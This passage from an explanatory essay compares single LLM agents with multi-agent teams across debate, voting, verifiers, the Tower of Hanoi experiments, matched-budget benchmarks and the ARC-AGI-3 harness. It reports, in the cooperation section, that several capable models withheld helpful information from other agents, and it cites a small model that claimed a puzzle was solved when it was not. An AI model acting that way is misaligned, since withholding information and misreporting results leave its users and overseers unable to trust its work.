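These averages include some large differences between subjects. On arithmetic, five copies of Qwen got 99% right by voting, but only 67% after three rounds in which every copy read all the others' replies. Debate did better than voting on some other subjects. For medical questions, Choi and colleagues told the copies to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists. The best form of debate got 84.2% of the 272 questions right, compared with 82.4% for the vote, a difference of five answers.

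Some of the earlier enthusiasm for debate may have come from a fault in the scoring. The scoring program has to find the final answer in each reply, and it can mark a correct reply wrong if it looks in the wrong place. When Choi and colleagues used the older method of finding answers on school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the model to write its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%.

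They also explain this mathematically. In their theory, each copy gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for each reply it saw with that answer, including its own.

Suppose five copies each begin with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five replies will be right and two wrong. Adding them gives weights of 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In a lucky round all five are right and the figure rises to 80%, while in an unlucky one all are wrong and it falls to 30%. More generally, if the weights add up to *S*, the right answer's share is *p*, and each copy sees *n* replies, then the expected share after the round is:

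(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. It can go up or down, but its expected next value always equals its present value. If real debates work this way, discussion alone does not make a copy more likely to be right. Discussion may also weaken the final vote, because copies that have read each other's answers are no longer independent.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. In the main case, all the copies start with the same beliefs and each one reads all the others. They all reply at the same time. Most importantly, the copies only count answers, so a careful proof carries no more weight than a guess. Defenders of debate can fairly object that this leaves out the point of arguing, which is that good reasons should persuade more often than bad ones.

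The experimental evidence on whether they persuade language models mostly supports Choi and colleagues. On most subjects, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. However, Qwen's copies fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic over five rounds, and Llama's copies rose from 63% to 70% in arithmetic between the first round and the second. These were small models from 2024, and models that are better at spotting a flawed argument might benefit more from debate, although a similar test with GPT-4 showed no clear advantage.

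### Checking answers

Choi and colleagues also showed how much debate could gain from a way to recognise right answers. They gave the software the answers in advance, and whenever a copy of Qwen got a question right, the software stopped that copy from changing its answer. After five rounds, the group averaged about 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for a vote. When the software instead protected answers that agreed with the majority, the group did no better than a vote.

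A working product has no answer key, but it can sometimes use a verifier, which is a program, proof checker, model or person that decides whether a proposed answer is right. If the right answer turns up only once in 59 tries, a vote may well choose a wrong answer that turned up more often, but a good verifier will still find the right one.

This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Anyone with a current timetable can confirm that a train runs on Sunday and reaches Turin before noon. Confirming that the train is the cheapest one that does so takes more work, because they have to compare it with all the others.

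Even a small error rate in the verifier matters when right answers are rare. Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept 99 wrong answers along with the 100 right ones, so an accepted answer is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Producing more answers won't help, because the proportion stays the same. If the verifier accepted only one wrong answer in 10,000, about 99% of the accepted answers would be right, with no change to the model.

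FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, shows what a good verifier makes possible. They applied it to the cap set problem, in which mathematicians look for the largest set of points, in a certain kind of grid, in which no three lie on a line. A language model wrote short programs for building such sets. Another program ran them, rejected invalid sets, scored the rest by size and returned the best programs to the model as examples to improve on. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known before had 496.

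Results like this took on the order of a million attempts, nearly all of them useless. The researchers also reported that the exact choice of language model made little difference, which suggests that the verifier and the repeated selection account for much of the success. People contributed too by choosing the problem, writing the scoring program and supplying the outline that the model had to complete.

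But a verifier can't discover anything by itself. There are about 10^170 possible 100-character strings of 50 symbols, so checking random ones would be hopeless. The model made the search possible by writing programs that were at least worth running.

Changing one part of a system at a time gives a clearer idea of what each part contributes. Novikov and colleagues did this in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that uses stronger models and can rewrite much longer programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On two test problems, results got worse when the researchers either used only a small language model or stopped the system from building on earlier solutions. Both the model's ability and the arrangement around it therefore mattered, although every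 version depended on an automatic scorer.

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can submit a thousand bad proofs without doing any harm. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so someone still has to do that. Business plans and essays have no comparable verifier. Developers often use another language model to judge them, but if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text, it may miss those mistakes.

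### The Tower of Hanoi in one reply

Splitting a task offers a different kind of gain. The clearest example is the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the last peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is simple, but a puzzle with *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

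*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) used the puzzle to test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models had to give the complete list of moves in one reply. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero. The result started an argument about whether such models reason at all.

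*BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning tests, includes a typical failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. The model's first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. The next 40 moves were also invalid, and the output ended at move 63 with a statement that every disk was in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves to solve.

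A single mistake ruins the whole solution, so length alone can make a competent solver fail. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) calculates that a model writing 10,000 tokens with no chance to correct itself has less than a 0.005% chance of a perfect answer if each token is right with probability 99.9%. Similarly, a model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the seven-disk puzzle on 28% of its tries, but the ten-disk puzzle only about three times in 100,000. The sudden collapse could therefore happen without a sudden loss of understanding. The *Comment* also warns against treating failure on long tasks as inevitable, because a model may detect its limits and adapt.

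Another objection concerns the same study's River Crossing puzzle, in which a group has to cross a river in a small boat. The *Comment* points out that some of the larger versions, on which the models scored zero, have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models had already failed on a much smaller version, which takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply, because a model that got 99% of moves right would solve that version about 90% of the time, so accumulated slips cannot explain the failure.

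Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Critics suggested that the models had already memorised it, which would make the instructions useless. The researchers then tried a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and instructions did not help there either, even though it needs fewer moves. The study is good evidence that these models often failed to carry out a procedure in one reply, but weaker evidence that they didn't understand it. It also doesn't show what they could do with tools. A model that wrote a short program to print the moves could solve far larger puzzles.

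### The same puzzle, one move at a time

Dividing the puzzle into stages is not enough alone. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested a model ten times at each size from three to ten disks, asking for a few moves at a time. On puzzles beyond its ability, the model used fewer tokens because it failed in the early stages. Shorter stages leave less room for mistakes within each stage, but one wrong move still spoils everything that follows.

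Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by holding a vote on every move. They used 20 disks and GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length before it answers. Each call to the model contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model had to return one move and the resulting position. The software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used that answer in the calls for the next move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

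We can work out why this is so reliable. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent, and there is only one wrong answer. Voting stops when either answer is *k* votes ahead. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it must contain *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is:

*p*^(*w* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*

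Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability:

*p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w* + *k*)

The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times the second. This is true of every such pair, whatever *w* is, so it must also be true of the totals. The odds of the right answer winning are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1. Turning the odds into a probability gives:

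1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each vote is right 99% of the time (*p* = 0.99), (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision roughly 99 times rarer.

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Expected wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 107 | practically zero |
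| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The improvement takes little computation for what it achieves. Reaching a lead of four takes just over four votes per move on average, so the whole puzzle needs about 4.3 million calls instead of one million. In the actual experiment, the model made a mistake on about one vote in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

It matters that the software voted at every move. If it had voted on complete solutions instead, almost every solution would have contained an error, and hardly any two would have matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computing needed rises exponentially with the number of moves each call has to produce. By their formula, a model with 99% accuracy would need over 10,000 times as much computing if each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one.

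Shared mistakes threatened this system, as they do any other vote. One move took 18 votes to settle, which would practically never happen if the errors were independent. In two sample wrong replies, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a pile, for the top one. The right answer eventually won. But if the misreading had been more common than the correct reading at any of the million positions, voting would probably have chosen the wrong move and ruined the run.

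To reduce such mistakes, the software threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long replies were usually a sign of confusion. Replies of normal length were wrong about 0.1% of the time, but those over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding long replies made it less likely that the first two votes on a move would both be wrong.

### Who solved the puzzle?

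The strongest objection to crediting the system is that people did the difficult part. The prompt gave the model a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The researchers also decided what counted as a step and what each call needed to know, so the model only had to repeat a small, routine task a million times.

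Meyerson and colleagues accept most of this. They distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out) and say they tested only execution. They add that when models weren't given a strategy, they most often suggested the same one themselves. If so, a single reply could have supplied the insight, and the million calls added the accuracy needed to use it.

The researchers also describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single agent could reach. This claim is too broad, because one agent that can write and run code could easily solve the puzzle. They acknowledge that a program could solve it, but say they chose the puzzle to study long tasks, not to find its solution. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but not of the broader claim. The "agents" were also calls to one model with nearly identical instructions, so an engineer could just as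 well describe the system as one model in a carefully designed loop.

In one respect, though, the experiment is closer to Minsky's theory than are groups of chatbots that debate or vote on whole problems. Each call to the model had a job about as narrow as that of one of Minsky's agents, and none needed to understand the whole task. Dennett's method suggests testing a member by replacing it with something simpler, and here a few lines of ordinary code could replace every call and make no mistakes. The experiment therefore supports the idea that simple parts can carry out a very long task together, but it provides little evidence about how such parts could find a plan.

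Meyerson and colleagues have started to address that problem, using multiplication as a test. In a preliminary experiment, some agents proposed ways to split a calculation into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and about 95% of the six-digit pairs, well above a single agent's accuracy. The agents chose the splits themselves this time, but people still designed the procedure for splitting, voting and recombining.

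## Compare one agent with many at equal compute

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than the single agent it beats, so its better score may come from the extra computing rather than teamwork. If one student gets an hour for an exam and five students working together get an hour each, the result won't show whether groups think better than individuals, because the group had five times as much working time. To find out what organisation adds, testers need an equal-compute comparison, in which every arrangement has the same limit on tokens or money.

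### A company's test of its own team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is the best-known case for teams. It describes Claude's Research feature, which answers questions that need a lot of searching. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search at the same time. Each has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The subagents send their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to search further.

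On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

Anthropic also reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so on average a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use accounted for 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The company concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a task.

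Anthropic was frank to publish this about its own product, but the figures have limits. Anthropic wrote and ran the test that produced the 90.2%. That figure is a relative improvement, so if the scores were percentages, the single agent can't have scored above about 53%. The 80% comes from a different test, BrowseComp, so we can't conclude that tokens produced four fifths of the gain on the internal test. An association with token use also doesn't prove that more tokens caused better answers, since an agent that finds a promising lead may keep working longer.

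Defenders of teams can reply that one agent may be unable to use four times the tokens, because its context window fills up and it has to cut or summarise what it found earlier. A team with several windows can keep going, so organising agents into a team makes it possible to use the extra tokens. That is a good reason to use a team, but it is weaker support for the idea that intelligence arises from agents working together, because a single agent with a larger window or a better model might do as well. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

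### Why a message cannot add information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that communication between agents helps, based on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

Imagine that two agents handle the question about Turin. One reads the timetable and writes a summary, and the other sees only the summary and names a train. Call the right answer *Y*, the full context *C* and the message *M*. The first agent writes *M* using only *C*, perhaps with some randomness in its choice of words. Anything that *M* reveals about *Y* must therefore have been in *C* already. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the inequality is:

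*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

For example, suppose four trains are equally likely to be the right one until somebody reads the timetable, which identifies it. The timetable then holds two bits of information about the answer, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one train out of four. If the summary includes only the fact that the right train leaves before nine, and two of the four do, it holds one bit, and the second agent can only guess between those two. A summary that names the train loses no information about the answer, but no summary can hold more than two bits about it.

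Tran and Kiela turn this into a claim about error rates. Whatever method is used to choose an answer from the message, a single agent with the full context could write the same message to itself, apply the same method and be wrong exactly as often. It might also find a better method that uses details the message left out. So the lowest error rate achievable with *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable with *M*.

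The proof is sound, but it applies to the best possible single agent, and a real one may do much worse. For one thing, information theory ignores the work of calculation. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so a message listing them as 83 and 97 adds no information, but it would save the next agent a lot of work. An equal-compute comparison partly answers this objection, because it also counts the tokens the first agent spent finding the factors.

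Real models also overlook things in long texts. Tran and Kiela account for this by supposing that the single agent effectively works from a damaged copy of the context. The inequality limits the message to the information in the original context, so the message could still hold more about the answer than the damaged copy does. This could happen when several agents each read a short passage carefully and take notes, while the single agent reads everything badly.

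The argument's most important limit is that agents can gather new information. An agent that searches the web or opens a file learns things that were not in any agent's context at the start, so its messages are no longer computed only from what the single agent has. A single agent could run the same searches one after another, if it had the time and enough context space for the results. The argument is therefore strong for agents discussing information they all already have, and much weaker for a system like Anthropic's.

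### The test with matched budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on two sets of questions, FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue. Answering these questions requires finding several facts in sequence, for example a museum's architect, then the architect's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. They ran the tests on four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

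They compared one agent with five kinds of team. In the first, a planner broke the question into steps that agents took in order. In the second, the planner broke it into subtasks that agents did at the same time. The third had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the fourth, two agents debated, and in the fifth, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. The single agent and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before its final answer, and each team divided its tokens among its members. The table gives the average percentage of right answers across all four models and both sets.

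| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Steps in order | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
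| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the best average at every budget from 500 tokens up. Its lead over the best team was 3 points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.3 at 10,000. The word "outperform" in the title therefore fits the middle budgets better than the large ones, where it is fairer to say that most teams eventually caught up. The single agent had almost reached its limit by 1,000 tokens, while the setup with independent answers and a judge kept improving up to 10,000.

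At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent, and debate led it by 8 points. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because no arrangement can reason usefully in so few tokens. Another reason to distrust it is that the limits did not bind Gemini tightly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team that worked in steps scored 65.4% on FRAMES with a limit of 100 tokens and 69.1% with a limit of 10,000, so the smaller limit can hardly have held it back. In a closer look at Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent's reasoning averaged about 260 tokens and the team's about 530, so equal limits did not produce equal use. This difference favoured the team, so it can't explain why the team did worse at that limit.

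Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on MuSiQue, where it scored three to five points higher in debate than alone at every budget from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela treat gaps of this size as ties because the margins of error overlap, which is reasonable for any single comparison. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model they tested, so it would be rash to conclude that teams lose their value as models improve. Rewording the questions had an effect of similar size. When Tran and Kiela had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the MuSiQue questions without changing their meaning, its score as a single agent rose from 33.1% to 35.8%.

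One agent and a team also get different questions right. Of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both as a single agent and as a team that worked in steps. Only the single agent got another 124 right, only the team got another 72 right, and both missed the remaining 714. The single agent had usually explored too few possibilities when only the team succeeded, and the team had usually drifted away from the question when only the single agent succeeded. A perfect verifier choosing between the two answers would have reached 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent, but there is no easy way to check answers to these questions.

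Tran and Kiela tested the idea of a damaged context by corrupting the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent still did better than the team that worked in steps. At 70%, the team did better. The team gained no such advantage when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. These results partly fit the theory, but few real documents are as corrupted as the 70% case, so the experiment doesn't show how often a team would help with an ordinary long report.

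### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

People use agents for much more than answering questions with short answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied tasks in which an agent has to act, look at the result and act again. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements on six benchmarks. All arrangements had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps.

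Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicated and a program joined their outputs. In a centralised team, one agent assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task with each other. A hybrid team combined a central agent with some direct discussion.

The results depended heavily on the task. On Finance Agent, which imitates the work of a junior financial analyst, the single agent averaged 34.9% and the centralised team 63.1%, which is 80.8% higher. On PlanCraft, which uses planning problems from the game Minecraft, the single agent averaged 56.8% and the independent team 17.0%, which is 70.0% lower. Even the best team on PlanCraft scored 39% lower than the single agent. Differences on other tasks were mostly smaller. The decentralised team did 9% better than the single agent at web research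 and 6% better at office tasks, while every kind of team did slightly worse at repairing software.

A typical PlanCraft task shows why teams did so badly. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto the crafting grid and makes the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory, so the first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up steps. Research on a company merger divides much better, because one agent can read official filings while another reads the news.

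The financial result is the strongest evidence here for the critic who defends assembled systems. But on the same test, the independent team, whose members never communicated with each other, improved on the single agent by 57%. That is a gain of roughly 20 points, compared with 28 for the centralised team. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from covering more ground in parallel, and a smaller part from coordination.

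Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense, since a strong agent leaves less to improve while the coordination overhead remains. The exact figure is less convincing because, with only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from the effect of the kind of task. PlanCraft, for example, had both a high starting score and tasks that had to be done in order. On the office tasks, the single agent averaged 62.9%, well above the threshold, yet the decentralised team did slightly better.

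Kim and colleagues also found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, in which the central agent could catch mistakes. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible on any task that one agent fails more than 6% of the time. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Centralised teams did better than independent ones on both measures, but the failure rate is closer to what a user would notice.

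The researchers used these results to build a formula that predicts how well a configuration will do. It explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated *R*² = 0.373). It was better at choosing an arrangement, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. So the formula may help in deciding which arrangement to try first, but it may be a poor guide to how much that arrangement will help. Some samples were also small. Both software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a single task changed the score by five percentage points.

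The study also matched compute imperfectly, because limiting the number of steps does not hold the number of tokens constant. The researchers measured a coordination overhead of 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid ones. If this means that the teams used more compute overall, their losses on PlanCraft look worse and their gains on financial analysis look less impressive.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. In a simulated Mars rover task, *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* found that one agent used far less time and far fewer tokens than a team of specialists, with no statistically reliable difference in decision accuracy. By contrast, *MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for combining models,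 reports that most methods of collaboration beat working alone in 61.0% of settings on average, by as much as 25.8%. This supports combining models, but the win rate doesn't measure how much compute the improvements required.

### What goes wrong between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into types. According to Kim and colleagues, it identifies 14 types, and the raters agreed closely on how to classify the failures, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tran and Kiela cite the same paper on how organising agents can make them drift off the task or lose information.

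Anthropic's engineers met similar problems. Early versions of their lead agent started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. More detailed instructions helped, which suggests that a better-designed team would avoid some of these failures.

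Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of coordination more directly. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve when it has all the information. Then they gave each of two copies of the same model half of the information, which was not enough to solve the puzzle alone, and let the copies exchange messages. The "tax" is the single agent's average score minus the pair's, over 50 attempts per puzzle. The single agent also got one chance to check and revise its answer, because the members of a pair can correct each other as they talk.

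All 11 models did worse in pairs than alone. The weakest models' success rates fell by roughly half, and stronger models' rates fell less. Every model's performance dropped most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path, less on questions about relationships, and least on puzzles about satisfying a set of constraints. Spatial puzzles suffer most because a single misunderstanding, such as one agent counting rows from the top and the other from the bottom, ruins every later step.

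Sun and colleagues traced the losses to four habits. The agents stated "facts" that neither had been given, did not ask for what they were missing, proposed an answer before putting the two halves together, and accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. When the researchers added an instruction against each habit, pairs recovered about 38% of the loss, give or take 14 points. The improvement from such a simple change is good evidence that many failures came from poor conversation rather than an inability to solve the puzzle.

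Stronger models may not always cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told models to maximise their group's revenue in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information that would have helped others. Reasoning skill may have carried over to cooperation more easily in Sun and colleagues' puzzles because the agents had one shared answer to find.

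### The cost of a larger team

Most teams in these experiments were small, but Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on tasks such as building an online shop or a library system. The title refers to a book by the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who observed that adding people to a software project can slow it down. One reason is that *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate, so a team of 8 has 28 pairs and a team of 32 has 496.

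The number of tokens used per agent fell at first, was lowest at around eight agents, and then rose. But the total kept rising as agents were added, so this doesn't show that eight is the best team size. For example, if one agent needs 10,000 tokens for an application and each of eight agents needs 6,000, the number per agent falls by 40%, but the total rises to 48,000. Tokens per agent also don't show whether the application works.

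Wu and colleagues checked the quality of a team they designed themselves, in which a coordinator directs specialists who seldom talk to each other directly. On five web applications, the team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older multi-agent system, but it used about four times as many tokens. In a separate comparison with Claude Code, a programming agent, the token counts were nearly equal, and the team scored 85.7% to Claude Code's 82.0%. The team took about a third longer. A difference of under four points means little with only five applications. The team had a large advantage only when it used far more tokens, which shows the confounding effect of unequal compute.

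How many tokens a team uses depends on its design, however. In many systems, a large model decides who works next and rereads the whole discussion each time. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration via System One-Guided Computational Division of Labor*, gave those decisions to very small models and kept the large model, GPT-4o, for the reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, this cut GPT-4o's token use by 44.9% to 97.2% compared with three other team designs. So a finding that teams are wasteful may apply only to the designs tested. But using fewer GPT-4o tokens than other teams doesn't show that the new design makes better use of compute than one agent.

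### How to run a fair comparison

A travel company choosing between one agent and a team to plan rail journeys across several countries should first set a budget and count everything against it, including prompts, messages between agents and the work of any coordinator. If the models have different prices, the budget should be in money, because a thousand tokens from a small subagent may cost much less than a thousand from the leader. The company should record how much of the budget each arrangement used. It should also try several budgets, since Tran and Kiela's ranking at 100 tokens was quite different from their ranking at 1,000.

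The single agent and the team need the same timetables, booking tools and instructions, apart from the lines that assign roles. Their prompts also need equally careful preparation. If engineers spend a month improving the team's prompts and five minutes on the single agent's, any difference in results will mostly reflect that unequal effort.

The single agent should be able to reread and correct its plan, as it did in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise the team may win only because its members checked each other's work. As with any supposed society of mind, another comparison should use independent copies of the same agent that vote on the answer. Kim and colleagues' independent team doesn't provide this comparison, because its program joined the outputs without comparing them or counting votes. Whole itineraries rarely match word for word, so the company could have the copies vote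 on each connection, or have a program reject itineraries with impossible connections.

The questions on which the arrangements disagree are the informative ones. In Tran and Kiela's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one agent and the team disagreed on 196 questions, and the single agent was right on 124 of them. If the two were equally good, we would expect each to be right on about 98, give or take 7, and a split as uneven as 124 to 72 would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tests. If the travel company's test has ten disagreements that split six to four, the company has learnt almost nothing about which arrangement is better, even if the team's score is higher.

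The company should then work out what the improvement costs. Suppose one agent plans 80 journeys out of 100 correctly for $4, and the team plans 88 correctly for $15. The eight extra journeys cost $11, or about $1.38 each, while the first 80 cost 5 cents each. The extra expense may be worthwhile if a missed connection would leave a family stranded overnight, but not if the customer can easily spot the mistake. The company should also consider time. Anthropic found that running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, so a company might reasonably pay for a team that is faster but no more accurate.

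Finally, the company should test any cases in which the information is really divided, such as when two railways each let only their own agent see which seats are free. A single agent that sees everything would probably do better than the pair, but nobody is allowed to build it. The company should instead compare the pair with one agent that has half the information, and with a simple program that sends both railways a fixed list of questions and passes the answers to one agent. If the program does just as well, the journeys needed shared data and the agents' conversation added nothing. If the pair finds journeys that both alternatives miss, the two agents have done something together that neither could have done alone, even with extra tokens.

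## Change the harness and keep the model fixed

A travel company that has compared one agent with a team still doesn't know how much the model contributed to either result, because both arrangements also depend on memory, tools and instructions. Testers can find out more by running the same model in two harnesses. Any difference in the score then comes from the software around the model, or from luck. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions.

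### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI, introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to plan each path so that the ghost will later hold a switch open.

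Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and reserves a further 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as well as on whether it finishes. Suppose a typical successful first-time human player completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*. The AI's score for that level is:

(*h* / *a*)²

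An AI can score at most 115% on a level. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so an AI that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. The final score is the average over all the games. A score of 11% could come from an AI that finished every level but took three times as many actions as a person, or from one that usually got stuck after the first two levels.

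The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would score much less than 100%, and OpenAI has estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

### Two ways to remember a game

At the launch in March 2026, the foundation planned to report official scores without a harness, because it wanted to measure the AI's intelligence and not that of people who had prepared software for these games. In practice there was still a very thin harness, a small program that sent each board to the model and carried out its reply. The foundation told the model in the prompt that it was playing a game and should try to win, and gave it no tools. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

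Even this thin harness changed over time. In posts quoted in the discussion *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation said it had reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward and would not retest six earlier models because of the cost.

OpenAI examined the harness in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but after every move it discarded the private reasoning the model had produced before acting. Without its earlier plans, the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One board takes about 4,100 characters, so the history had room for roughly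 40 boards, while many games take hundreds of moves.

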